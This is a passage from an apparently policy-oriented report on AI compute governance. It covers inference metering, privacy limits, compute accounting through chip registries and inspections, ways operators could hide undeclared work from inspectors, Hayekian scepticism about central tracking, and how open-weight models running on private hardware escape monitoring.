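| Small provider | 10 billion | 2 × 10²¹ | 5,000 | 6 × 10²² |

A training run's total compute is fixed once the run ends, but inference compute accumulates for as long as people use the model. Even the small provider would exceed a threshold on total compute after nearly 14 years. A threshold for inference therefore has to be a rate, such as FLOP per month. The monthly rates in the last column differ by a factor of a thousand across the three services, and they would stay constant if use did.

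A deployment's compute can fall without its use falling. If a provider replaced its model with one that had half as many active parameters, its inference compute would halve even if customers used it as much as before. Anyone comparing a deployment's use over several years would need token counts as well as FLOP.

### Two proposals for counting inference

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, considers having cloud companies track inference on each model and flag use that exceeds the model's own training compute by a set amount. The cloud company would report this use unless it was authorised or came from a trusted party, and the regulator could then investigate.

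The proposal does not specify whether to count all inference on a model or only one customer's share. If a model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the large provider in the table would use that much on inference in 50 days. Inference on most successful models would probably exceed their training compute eventually. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) repeats a report that inference uses about four times as much compute as training, well above the roughly even split that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI. A trigger based on all use would mostly identify popular models. A trigger for each customer would be far more selective, because one customer would need about 500 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. It also seems closer to what Caputo has in mind, since he exempts trusted parties.

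A threshold tied to training compute also restricts models trained with little compute the most. A small model with 10 billion active parameters and 10²³ FLOP of training would reach its limit after 5 trillion tokens, a hundredth as many, though it is probably less dangerous. The cloud company often has neither figure it needs, because the developer knows the training compute and the model provider counts the tokens. The scheme would work better if the model provider did the tracking.

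Caputo himself is cautious about the idea. He calls it more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because someone has to find out what the compute is for. He also doubts that it would work if models can become dangerous without unusual amounts of inference.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, is more sceptical still, writing that adding inference to the existing training thresholds "would face serious problems". One is that a regulator can know a model's training compute before release, but the inference total builds up only once people are using it. Ord also notes that extra inference often stops helping after a point. A GPT-4-level model might make little use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute.

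A large total can also come from many small uses. A million people who each ask one short question may use as much compute as one person who sets a model to work on a single hard problem, but only the second case is likely to draw unusual abilities from the model. To address that case, Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest amount of reasoning a customer can set for a single call to the model. Auditors would check the declaration against signed technical specifications and logs, and tests for dangerous capabilities would run at the declared maximum. The proposal covers only models that customers reach through a provider. For openly released models, the developer would state the figure in the model's documentation.

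This rule is simple to follow and would make safety tests more realistic. It would add almost nothing to what a regulator knows about allocation, because a maximum doesn't show how much compute is used. It also doesn't limit the total for a task. Caparelli Piochi notes that one task by an AI agent can involve hundreds of calls. With a limit of 100,000 tokens per call, 300 calls could use 30 million tokens, or 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at 100 billion active parameters. That is close to the most an H100 can do in an hour. The poster warns that total inference by agents can far exceed a model's training compute. This is true of millions of such tasks combined, but a single task uses far less compute than training.

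### Privacy and commercial secrecy

The most serious objection to direct metering is that it could let a government watch how people use AI. Ansari thinks monitoring individual queries is legally closer to intercepting communications than to financial reporting. The comparison is fair for records of single requests, even if they leave out the text. Suppose a log contains only the account, the time, the model and the number of tokens. If a corporate law firm sent thousands of long inputs over one weekend and got short answers, the log would suggest an urgent document review and perhaps a merger. The same data for one person's account would show when they work, when they sleep and when their habits change.

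But a regulator who wants to know how compute is divided among deployments needs only a monthly total for each one, which leaves out nearly all the detail about individual requests. Some privacy risk remains for small or sensitive services. If a clinic registers a deployment as an HIV advice line with 40 users, the label and the total already reveal something about those users. Published figures would need more protection than confidential ones, such as added random noise.

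Providers delete many detailed records quickly. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and customers can arrange to have their content left out or not retained. Google keeps such logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain powerful models, including several of Anthropic's Claude models on Google's service, regardless of Anthropic's own practice. These logs can include prompts and answers. Billing requires only token counts, which a provider needs even for customers whose text it doesn't keep, so metering is compatible with strict privacy settings. Under those settings, however, a regulator who notices an unusual total may find that nobody can still tell what the tokens were used for.

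Data-protection law probably allows the collection of total usage figures, but it may not allow the collection of detailed records of individual requests. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people, so it would generally not cover a bank's monthly token count, but it would cover a log of one employee's requests. A law can require companies to hand over personal data if the requirement serves a public interest and is proportionate. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store records of who contacted whom and when, without the content, because such a blanket duty intruded too far on private life. A duty to report every AI request would be open to the same challenge. Ansari considers it unresolved whether the GDPR and US privacy laws permit monitoring of individual queries in the detail that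 enforcement would need. He adds that the user, the provider and the data centre may be in three different countries, so more than one set of rules could apply.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Token totals by customer would show a competitor which products are growing and which clients are worth approaching. The conversion to FLOP is even more sensitive, because it depends on the number of active parameters, which the leading providers generally don't publish. A provider could do the conversion itself and report only FLOP, but then a regulator could not tell a correct figure from one that was half the true value, even if the token count was exact. Inspectors could check the conversion factors on the provider's premises, which would keep the factors out of the reports, but they would have to return whenever the provider changed its models or its routing.

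## The case for measuring total capacity and accounting for its use

The main argument for starting from hardware is that an auditor who knows a provider's total capacity can ask about compute the provider hasn't reported. If a provider with 100,000 chips reported half of its true inference compute, it would have to explain what the rest of its chips were doing. An auditor with only token counts and conversion factors would have no basis for asking. A company can describe its deployments however it likes, but its chips can perform only so many operations in a quarter. A regulator that has counted the chips and checked the declared uses can subtract those uses from the total and investigate only what remains.

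*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) outlines this approach, called compute accounting, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works through the measurements it would need. Both papers are about how rival states could check each other's promises, so they assume an opponent with a government's money and skill who is determined to cheat. A national regulator that supervises companies would usually face a weaker opponent.

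### From a chip count to a remainder

To measure total capacity, operators first register every AI chip, along with its owner and location. Inspectors then visit each data centre to check that a random sample of the chips is there, and cameras and controlled gates help catch anyone who moves chips between visits. New chips are fairly easy to register because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Older chips are harder to register because millions are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central body that had tracked them.

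Next, the operator declares what the chips did. For training, it hands over the code, the data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through. For inference, it hands over prompts and outputs. Baker and colleagues propose sending all this to computers that both sides trust, which would release only a brief result, such as pass or fail.

An inspector doesn't have the resources to repeat a whole training run, but can repeat random parts of it. The inspector loads one checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared data, and sees whether the result roughly matches the next checkpoint. For inference, the inspector gives a sample of the prompts to the declared model and compares the outputs. If the operator invented 1% of the segments, 300 random checks would find at least one of them 95% of the time.

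An operator could still cheat by joining the records of two unrelated training runs and presenting them as one. Every segment would reproduce correctly except the one at the join, which a random sample would probably miss. The inspector can guard against this by checking every segment with tests that take little compute, such as a search for sudden jumps in the model's weights. Baker and colleagues also want the operator to use starting weights and a data order that the inspector can confirm are random, which makes it hard to work backwards from a desired result. This second defence doesn't work when the model generates its own data during training, as in much reinforcement learning.

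A more practical problem is that re-running inference requires the original prompts. An inspector who arrived at the end of a quarter would find at most about a third of the quarter's traffic in OpenAI's 30-day logs. Operators would have to save a protected random sample of requests as they came in. Baker and colleagues expect the storage itself to cost little.

Re-running samples of the declared work confirms that it took place, but the operator may have done other work as well. The inspector therefore needs an independent measure of everything the chips did, from which to subtract the confirmed uses. Some of the remainder will be innocent, such as climate models or drug simulations run on AI chips, and inspectors can re-run samples of many of these too. If the operator can't explain the rest, Baker and colleagues suggest moving from questions to a focused investigation, and then perhaps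 pausing the cluster temporarily.

### Three ways to measure the total

The simplest measure is chip-hours, which an electricity meter on each server can count. To compare them with declared work, the inspector has to assume a utilisation:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

A declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP accounts for about 6.9 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation and a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. If the operator's chips were active for 8 million chip-hours, it must still explain the other 1.1 million. The inspector should assume a high utilisation, because a low one would let the operator claim more chip-hours than the declared work needed and secretly use the surplus.

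The second method estimates operations from electricity:

total operations = power × time × operations per joule.

The last term is the difficult one because, according to Baker and colleagues, it depends on the precision of the numbers, how often the chip fetches data from memory, its clock speed and even the weather. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. The same power reading may therefore fit several kinds of work with different numbers of operations, and the operator could declare the one with the fewest.

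Accuracy also depends on where the meters are placed. A few ordinary meters can measure a whole data centre, but their readings include cooling, networking and general-purpose processors, which the inspector has to estimate and subtract. Measuring each AI chip separately removes most of that error but may require changes to the servers, and covering every data-centre AI chip would take millions of devices. One sensor per rack is a compromise that needs fewer devices but has a larger error than measuring each chip.

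In the third method, the inspector compares the pattern of power draw or network traffic with the pattern the declared work should produce. This is a detailed form of workload classification, and an operator might defeat it by doing the declared work in fewer chip-hours while keeping the same pattern.

### Useful operations and performed operations

Sensors that measure operations count everything the hardware performs, while a declaration usually counts only the operations the model needs. The two figures can differ a lot in training. The model first processes a batch of data to make predictions (the forward pass), then works back through the same steps to calculate how to adjust its weights (the backward pass). The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard some and have the chips recalculate them.

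Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and the sensors measure 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ might be recomputation or a second, secret workload. By the usual rule of thumb, the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, so repeating the entire forward pass once would raise the total by a third, to about 1.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The remaining 0.17 × 10²⁵ would need a different explanation, such as steps the developer repeated after a crash.

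The developer could also claim more recomputation than it performed. If the declared run really took only 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, the developer could use the other 0.3 × 10²⁵ for something else and report them as recomputation. Baker and colleagues would limit this by capping the ratio of performed to useful operations. The strictest cap, a ratio of one, would ban recomputation and make training much less efficient.

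Inference has no backward pass, so the counts of useful and performed operations are normally equal, and the electricity method suits inference better than training. The counts would differ if the provider used speculative decoding, because of the rejected drafts. A reporting law would have to specify which count applies, since a training run with 0.8 × 10²⁵ useful operations and 1.2 × 10²⁵ performed ones would exceed a 10²⁵ threshold only if the law counted performed operations.

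### An error budget for one site

A data centre with 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, delivers this much at 40% utilisation in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds):

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Suppose a site performs about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and inspectors can account for 95% of it. The unexplained 5% is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for one model. To bring the remainder below that threshold, the inspectors would have to account for about 97% of the site's compute.

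Several errors could produce a remainder of this size or hide one, and they differ greatly in importance. These examples are for the same site and period:

| Error | Example | Compute it could hide (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Inspectors miss 1,000 chips | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Running time | Meters miss one day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Operations per joule | Estimate is 3% too low | 9.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Utilisation | Inspectors assume 40%, chips achieve 45% | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |

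More careful inspection would fix the first two errors. Utilisation is harder to estimate. Baker and colleagues report that it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. An operator that quietly raised it from 40% to 45% could finish 90 days of declared work in 80 days and use the whole site for undeclared work in the remaining ten.

If the inspectors assumed 45% as a precaution, an honest operator that achieved only 40% could explain just 89% of its chip-hours and would face questions about 24 million chip-hours that it had used exactly as declared. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors help such an operator become more efficient. That may be reasonable between governments, but it would be an odd job for a regulator to take on for hundreds of companies.

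How much a 5% remainder matters depends on what the regulator fears. Training a recent frontier model took around 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer using only the remainder would need about 19 months to match it. Accounting at this accuracy would therefore make it very hard to train a secret frontier model at a known site within a quarter, but it would not rule out smaller projects. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips working for several months, and 5% of this site's capacity over a quarter equals 5,000 chips running for three months. They accept that measurement from outside the chip is best suited to cases where a small undeclared share is not a major concern.

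The same unaccounted-for share of capacity amounts to more compute at a larger site. At a site with 10,000 chips, 5% over 90 days is 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. But a developer could combine this compute from ten such sites, because training methods that need less communication between chips are making it easier to spread one run across several sites.

### Which of the four questions it answers

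Compute accounting is the best available way to determine how much compute exists, provided the inventory is complete. A registry of owners also partly shows who controls that compute, though inspectors would need rental contracts to find the users. To check what kind of work a site does, inspectors can re-run samples and confirm how much of its compute went to declared training and how much to declared inference. The amount left unconfirmed limits how far the declared split could be wrong.

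An inspector can't tell from power measurements and re-run samples which deployments the inference served. Suppose a provider declares 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of inference, with 60% for a consumer chatbot and 40% for a bank's software. The inspector can re-run samples of both and confirm that the declared model produced the outputs. But if the provider had swapped the two labels, the chips would have drawn the same power and the samples would still have matched. Checking the labels requires account records or the customers' own logs.

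Small deployments also use too little compute to distinguish from the error. A deployment that generates a billion replies in 90 days, at 100 trillion operations each, uses about 10²³ FLOP, or 0.03% of the site's total. The 5% remainder is enough compute for roughly 160 billion such replies.

Accounting helps check a provider's conversion from tokens to FLOP, since a factor that was too low would leave some compute unaccounted for. An inflated factor is harder to catch, because a provider could use it to cover secret work. Baker and colleagues describe a provider that counts the same work several times, pads its code with calculations that it never runs, or attributes outputs to a large model when it produced them with less compute. Inspectors could look for duplicates in the first case and require intermediate results that match the declared model's in the last. Padding seems the hardest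 to detect. A regulator would get the most from combining the two approaches, using the provider's meters to divide the total among deployments and the chip accounts to check the total.

### What exists and what has to be built

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed twenty ways of using hardware to monitor or control AI. He used the same four labels as in his review of inference, though here a working prototype is enough for "currently deployable", and "requires R&D" means that none exists. As of April 2026, the parts most relevant to compute accounting were rated as follows:

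| Part | Rating |
|---|---|
| Site inspections | Currently deployable |
| Cloud billing records | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Metering operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Re-running saved parts of training | Requires R&D |

Power monitoring rates much higher here than in Ansari's review of inference, because that review covered the energy used by each request and this one covers whole sites. But he found no published study of how often power-based detection of training gives false alarms. He based the ratings on published work and took the more cautious view when sources disagreed. The ratings suggest that a regulator could soon count chips reliably, but would have to wait longer to check reliably what the chips did.

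Some components have run on real hardware. Ansari thinks a national regulator could adapt the counters already built into Nvidia's H100 where operators cooperate, but he considers them a weak defence against an operator that wants to cheat. Researchers have also tested re-running training in limited experiments. Baker and colleagues report that in some of these, random variation between runs was small compared with the signs of cheating. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run an agreed program without seeing each other's data, in safety tests with Anthropic. The pilot tested the secrecy that accounting needs, but not the accounting itself. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed suitable sensors, tamper-proof server cases and a good model of the link between power and operations as open problems.

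How long a scheme would take depends on whether it uses existing chips. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start a registry and physical inspections within a year. They estimate one to two years to develop a secure processor that sits beside each existing chip and monitors it, and another year to produce and install it. Building the security into the chips themselves takes longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years until enough of the new chips are in use.

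Costs are even less certain. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, which is a strong argument for adding devices to existing chips where possible. Among experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most pessimistic thought verification built into hardware could not work between states, while the most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars. That figure seems too low for the millions of devices needed, unless it excludes most of the installation cost.

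### Chips outside the inventory

All of this applies only to chips the regulator knows about. Baker and colleagues observe that a cheat will choose the weakest point in the system, so a government that expects good meters at its declared sites has a reason to put its secret project elsewhere, where more accurate sensors at those sites would not detect it.

Supporters reply that inspectors should track chips, because data centres are too easy to hide. Scher and Thiergart doubt that searches could reliably find secret data centres, except perhaps those with more than about 50,000 AI chips. A register that tracks chips from the factory onward would show that a shipment had never arrived at a declared site, even if nobody knew where it had gone. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could help search for it.

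This reply is convincing for new chips. For existing ones, inspectors would have to reconstruct the record from sales documents and visits, and it could have large gaps. Epoch AI's estimates imply that chip makers had sold 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 that were not yet running. Most were probably waiting for installation, but a regulator without a register could not tell a delayed shipment from a diverted one. The reply also depends on chip production staying in a few factories. Ansari warns that production may spread, perhaps before the slower technologies are ready.

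### Access to secret facilities

Re-running samples requires a developer's model weights and code. Scher and Thiergart expect that governments in an AI race would guard these as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons, and a government might also refuse to let foreign inspectors near a military data centre. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that even a site's location or capacity may reveal other strategic information.

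Arms control offers some precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency read the logs of measuring devices at nuclear sites while the owner's staff watch. Baker and colleagues would apply the same approach to re-running. The inspecting side would supply and secure the chips for a small trusted cluster, and the inspected side would control everything that left the room. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order", because each government would have to be satisfied that the other had not built in a way to steal its secrets.

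They prefer an approach that needs no access to code. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The outside connections could carry text to and from users but would be too slow for the groups to train a large model together. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement by examining the cables and installing cameras. They would then know that a site was not contributing to a large training run, without having to account for each operation. However, the slow connections might block ordinary uses that involve images or video. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at normal internet speeds, so the limit on outside connections might have to become stricter over time.

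A national regulator has a simpler option for companies, since the law can require them to admit inspectors. But it may still have to exempt the government's own military and intelligence sites. One exempt site with 100,000 chips would leave about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP unaccounted for every 90 days, twenty times the 5% that would be missed at an inspected site of the same size.

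## The case that no central body can track allocation

Registers, meters and inspections all leave some compute unexplained. Their supporters expect better equipment and broader legal powers to shrink the gap, but sceptics think part of it is permanent, for two independent reasons. The first is that only the people close to a deployment know what it is for, which would be true even if five companies owned every chip in the world. The second is that useful AI increasingly runs on hardware that no regulator has registered, so some compute would go untracked even if every registered user labelled its work perfectly.

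### Hayek on what a centre can know

The first argument comes from a dispute about socialism. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning, by which he meant directing a whole economy by one unified plan. He objected that no planner ever has all the facts, because each person holds only a few of them and one person's facts often contradict another's. He accepted that a planner who did have them all could work out the best use of resources by logic alone.

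Hayek conceded that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with what he called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which house will come up for sale. This knowledge is valuable only to someone who can act on it before the ship leaves or the house is sold. By the time a central board had collected such facts and issued its orders, many of the facts would be out of date.

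The board also cannot get this knowledge from statistics. To produce a total, a statistician has to treat things that differ in place and quality as the same, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek added that totals look steadier than the activity they summarize, because people adjust every day and one supplier steps in when another fails. A planner who sees a steady total may therefore think little has changed.

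Hayek's alternative to central planning was the price system. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it. Most never learn why tin is scarcer, but they only need to know that it is, and they can see that from the price.

Hayek doesn't use the word "tacit" in the essay, but later writers have made tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it, part of the argument. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, includes both tacit knowledge and the problem of reaction time in his reconstruction. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the argument to AI law. He asks which combination of cloud computing resources would keep a company's research costs lowest while giving acceptable performance under a changing workload. He thinks nobody can know the answer before the company has to choose, so lawmakers could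 not collect it however much data they had.

### The hospital and the fraud

Suppose two customers of a model provider each use 2 billion tokens in a month on the same model. One is a hospital that summarises patients' notes, and the other is a gang that writes messages impersonating a bank. Their chip-hours and bills could also be identical. Even reading the text might not expose the gang, because a message asking someone to confirm a payment reads the same whether the bank or the gang sent it. The gang's members know who sent it, and a suspicious colleague or a victim may know too.

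Uses also change faster than records do. The hospital could switch in an afternoon from summarising notes to writing insurance letters by changing its instructions to the model. The account, the key and perhaps the monthly total would stay the same, but the deployment's registered purpose would be wrong.

Prices don't help here. If chips become scarce, the price of a chip-hour rises and the hospital and the gang both have a reason to use fewer, which is what Hayek wanted a price to do. But the price ranks uses by what people will pay, and a regulator usually wants to rank them by the harm they might do. Gogoll makes a similar point about ethics in software companies, where he finds no equivalent of the price system to bring together what different employees know.

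He also describes how knowledge can get lost inside one honest firm. A developer knows that a program keeps deleted data in temporary storage for 72 hours but sees this as an engineering compromise, while a manager who would recognise a privacy problem doesn't know about the storage. A regulator who asked this firm what the program did could get a sincere answer that left out the storage. Anthropic's rough estimate of its safety compute suggests that even a company looking at its own chips has difficulty recording what they are used for.

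However, the argument is much weaker for the amount of compute used than for its purpose. Hayek described knowledge that nobody had gathered in one place, whereas model providers already collect token counts by account for billing. Dickinson's example also concerns a choice that the company hasn't yet made. Once it has rented the chips, the invoice shows what it chose, and a regulator who only wants to record the choice doesn't need to know whether it was the best.

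### A simulated planner

A common reply to Hayek is that computers have solved his problem. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) examines a simulation that compares a central planner with two kinds of market. Each simulated world has 150 industries, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner receives an imperfect estimate of demand, calculates how much every industry must produce to meet it, and gives priority to essential goods. In the markets, firms respond to prices over ten rounds. A separate part of the program scores the results on eleven kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality and pollution.

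The planner performed best in every world. Its average loss was 0.10 in the ten main worlds, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for a version with more trading between markets and more protection against shortages. Its estimates of demand were wrong by 3.27% on average.

That error seems small largely because of a setting the programmer chose. When nobody is tampering with the data, the program multiplies true demand by a random error with a spread of 0.04. If this figure is a standard deviation, it would produce an average error of about 3.2% on its own. The planner also received much correct information, including each industry's capacity and required inputs, and an array of "hidden" local conditions. Fernández Salguero points out that in a fairer test a central authority would see only reports, audits, administrative data and delayed aggregates. The markets were also handicapped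 because, in a typical world, 61 of the 150 industries had no firm and no firm could enter them.

He therefore doesn't claim that planning works better. The result also doesn't answer Hayek, because the planner started with much of the knowledge that Hayek said it could not get. A comparable regulator of compute would already know each site's capacity and each deployment's purpose, and would only have to estimate demand. The simulation does suggest that arithmetic is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the program solved the central equations for 2,600 industries in less than a hundredth of a second.

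A side experiment more relevant to monitoring tested 1,500 simulated participants who exaggerated their needs by 15% to 140%, and an audit caught 91% of the exaggerations. The audit worked because it had a separate, slightly inaccurate measure of each participant's true need. A compute regulator can get a similar measure of a data centre's capacity from chip counts and power meters, but it has no comparable way to measure what a deployment is for.

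### Watching is easier than planning

Hayek's target was an authority that decides who gets what. To do that well, it would have to compare the value of every use of compute with every alternative, and do so before the chips were needed. An authority that only observes has an easier job:

| Task | What the authority has to know | How far Hayek's argument applies |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who gets compute | The value of each use compared with all others, in advance | Fully |
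| Keep an account of every deployment | The amount used and a correct label for each | To the labels, much less to the amounts |
| Look for large anomalies | The amounts used by large customers and what is normal for them | Mainly to explaining an anomaly |

Outsiders already monitor compute at the level of whole companies. Epoch AI, which has no legal power to demand records, estimates compute for the largest developers. Its estimates are too rough for planning how compute is allocated but still useful for monitoring it.

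The third task is easier still because it covers few cases. Suppose a provider serves 100,000 deployments, ten of them fraudulent, and an alarm flags nine of the ten but also 1% of the honest ones. The regulator would have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms to find the nine frauds. If the regulator monitored only the 200 largest deployments, the same alarm would produce about two false alarms, which an official could check by phoning both companies.

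Sceptics reply that spotting an anomaly requires knowing what is normal, and that only people close to the use know this. A tenfold rise in a customer's tokens could follow a product launch, a change of model or a new fraud. Goemans and colleagues are sympathetic to some cloud monitoring, but they doubt that misuse will stand out in patterns of compute. They give the example of searching software for weaknesses, which takes a lot of inference. Companies repairing their programs and criminals trying to break in may use similar amounts.

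Goemans and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in compute, combined with a warning from software that scans for dangerous content, might justify looking at selected records, unless the use fits a verified customer's legitimate work. This is probably better than relying on compute alone, but it supports much of the sceptics' argument, because it is the content that separates the harmful case from the rest. They also question whether monitoring content on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially possible.

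A second reply is that monitoring becomes directing as soon as the authority acts. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a government could order a cloud operator to stop serving a customer. To do this sensibly, officials would need to know what else would stop, which might include the hospital's notes. This is true, but they would need that knowledge in only a handful of cases and could begin by asking the company. Hayek wanted such decisions left to the "man on the spot", and an official who questions the company uses what that person knows.

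The people who know most about how compute is used may also have the most reason to lie about it. In Hayek's market, people use what they know for their own gain, and prices change as a result. A regulator who sends out a questionnaire is asking them to give that knowledge away, perhaps against their own interests. The sceptics are right that a regulator can't expect truthful labels for every deployment, but their case is much weaker against one who collects compute totals from large providers and investigates a few of them.

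### Capability without a large training run

The diffusion argument begins with the training thresholds in existing law. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord observes that these thresholds regulate models as dangerous objects. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP exceeds the EU's threshold no matter who runs it. If the law also counted inference, a model's status would depend on how people used it.

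He offers a rule of thumb for the effect of extra inference, measured in powers of ten:

effective scale = training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute.

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times its normal inference would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, close to the 27 of a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The same model answering short questions would stay at 24. A regulator could not tell which side of a threshold the model fell on without knowing how much compute each user spent on each task, and sceptics think a central body can't get that information. Ord considers a rule that would cover models above 10²⁴ FLOP if their developers have trained them to benefit from long reasoning. The rule would again apply to models rather than to how they are used, though he expects it to be more complicated and its boundaries to be less clear.

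Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that cheap models will come close to the best ones. They start from a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

loss = 1,070 × C⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7,

where C is training compute in FLOP. More compute lowers the loss, but by less and less, and never below 1.7. They then compare a developer that always spends $1,000 with a leader that starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Better chips and methods help both, multiplying what a dollar buys by about 3.9 a year. With these figures the gap develops as follows:

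| Years | Leader's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |

After ten years, the leader spends 340,000 times as much as its rival, but its advantage is less than half what it was in year three.

The formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning or for models that learn from data they generate themselves, and frontier developers now rely heavily on both. Small differences in loss can also matter a lot, for example when two models compete directly. The calculation is therefore a weak guide to how far cheap models will catch up.

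Measured gaps between open-weight and closed models are better evidence. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its general index of capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026. Open-weight models are still behind, but if the gap stays this short, anything a closed model can do will soon be possible on a machine that sends no usage records to anyone.

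Users can improve a model without training a larger one. Goemans and colleagues call these improvements non-model gains and divide them by source: more inference, better surrounding software (tools, instructions and ways for several copies to cooperate), and special assets such as classified data. They cite a case in which a new way of combining many attempts at a problem let a model with 4 billion parameters perform as well as OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini at its high setting. Anyone can copy such a technique once it is published. Better software can also make a deployment more capable without using more tokens, so even a perfect record of compute would miss some changes in risk.

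### How much runs on private machines

Open-weight models have become fairly easy to run at home or in an office. *llama.cpp*, a free program described in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), runs them on the user's own computer, and popular applications such as LM Studio depend on it. The user needs no cloud account and receives no bill for tokens. Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier, though the real lag may be longer because developers often tune small models to do well on tests.

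Companies have their own reasons to run models in-house. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) mentions keeping sensitive data away from outside providers and avoiding sudden changes in their prices and quotas. In January, *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reported tests of four open-weight models on gaming cards and concluded that small firms could match the cost of commercial services. The largest open-weight models need much more memory. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) puts the hardware for them at more than $200,000, compared with about $2,000 for a small model.

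This evidence shows what people can run on their own hardware, but there seems to be no public measurement of how much they actually run on it. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) claims that consumer hardware could handle 70–80% of companies' AI inference. The claim is based on how fast such hardware produces text, without a survey of the work companies actually do, so it doesn't show how much of their inference runs on that hardware.

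The share of AI compute owned by the five largest companies has been rising, and Epoch AI thinks the leading AI developers may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. Such concentration seems to weaken the case that no central body can track allocation. But these estimates cover specialised AI chips, so they probably leave out most gaming cards and laptops. Private use could grow even as data-centre compute becomes more concentrated.

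### Whether small uses matter

By a rough calculation, one private machine contributes very little. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* gives the example of an Apple computer running a 70-billion-parameter model, compressed to 38 gigabytes. The computer must read the whole model from memory for each token, so at 400 gigabytes a second it can produce 10 or 11 tokens a second. Running without a break for 30 days, it would produce about 27 million tokens and perform around 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly half of what an H100 can do in an hour at full speed. Matching the medium-sized provider in the earlier example, which produces 2 trillion tokens a day, would take about 2.2 million such computers.

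As AI spreads to private machines, the smallest uses therefore disappear from view first. Private laptops hardly matter to a regulator estimating who could run a hundred thousand AI agents for months, but they matter a great deal if it wants to find everyone who could use a model to write malicious software, because one machine may be enough for that.

The sceptics' two claims about inference are also in tension. If long reasoning is what makes a modest model dangerous, its user has to supply the chips for that reasoning. Ord expects this to make open-weight models less attractive and less of a risk. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the Apple computer would need about 33 days to generate the 30 million tokens in the earlier example of a 300-call agent task. Anyone with many such tasks would have to rent or buy a large number of chips, which a regulator would be more likely to notice.

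But small models weaken this reply. By the same calculation, a 4-billion-parameter model would produce 30 million tokens in about two days, or somewhat longer if each call had to process a lot of earlier text. That model would be less capable, and extra reasoning would not always make up the difference. Goemans and colleagues accept that the base model still limits what inference and clever software can achieve. They worry that the minimum capability available to everyone keeps rising, so that more people can do serious harm even if the most capable systems stay in large data centres.

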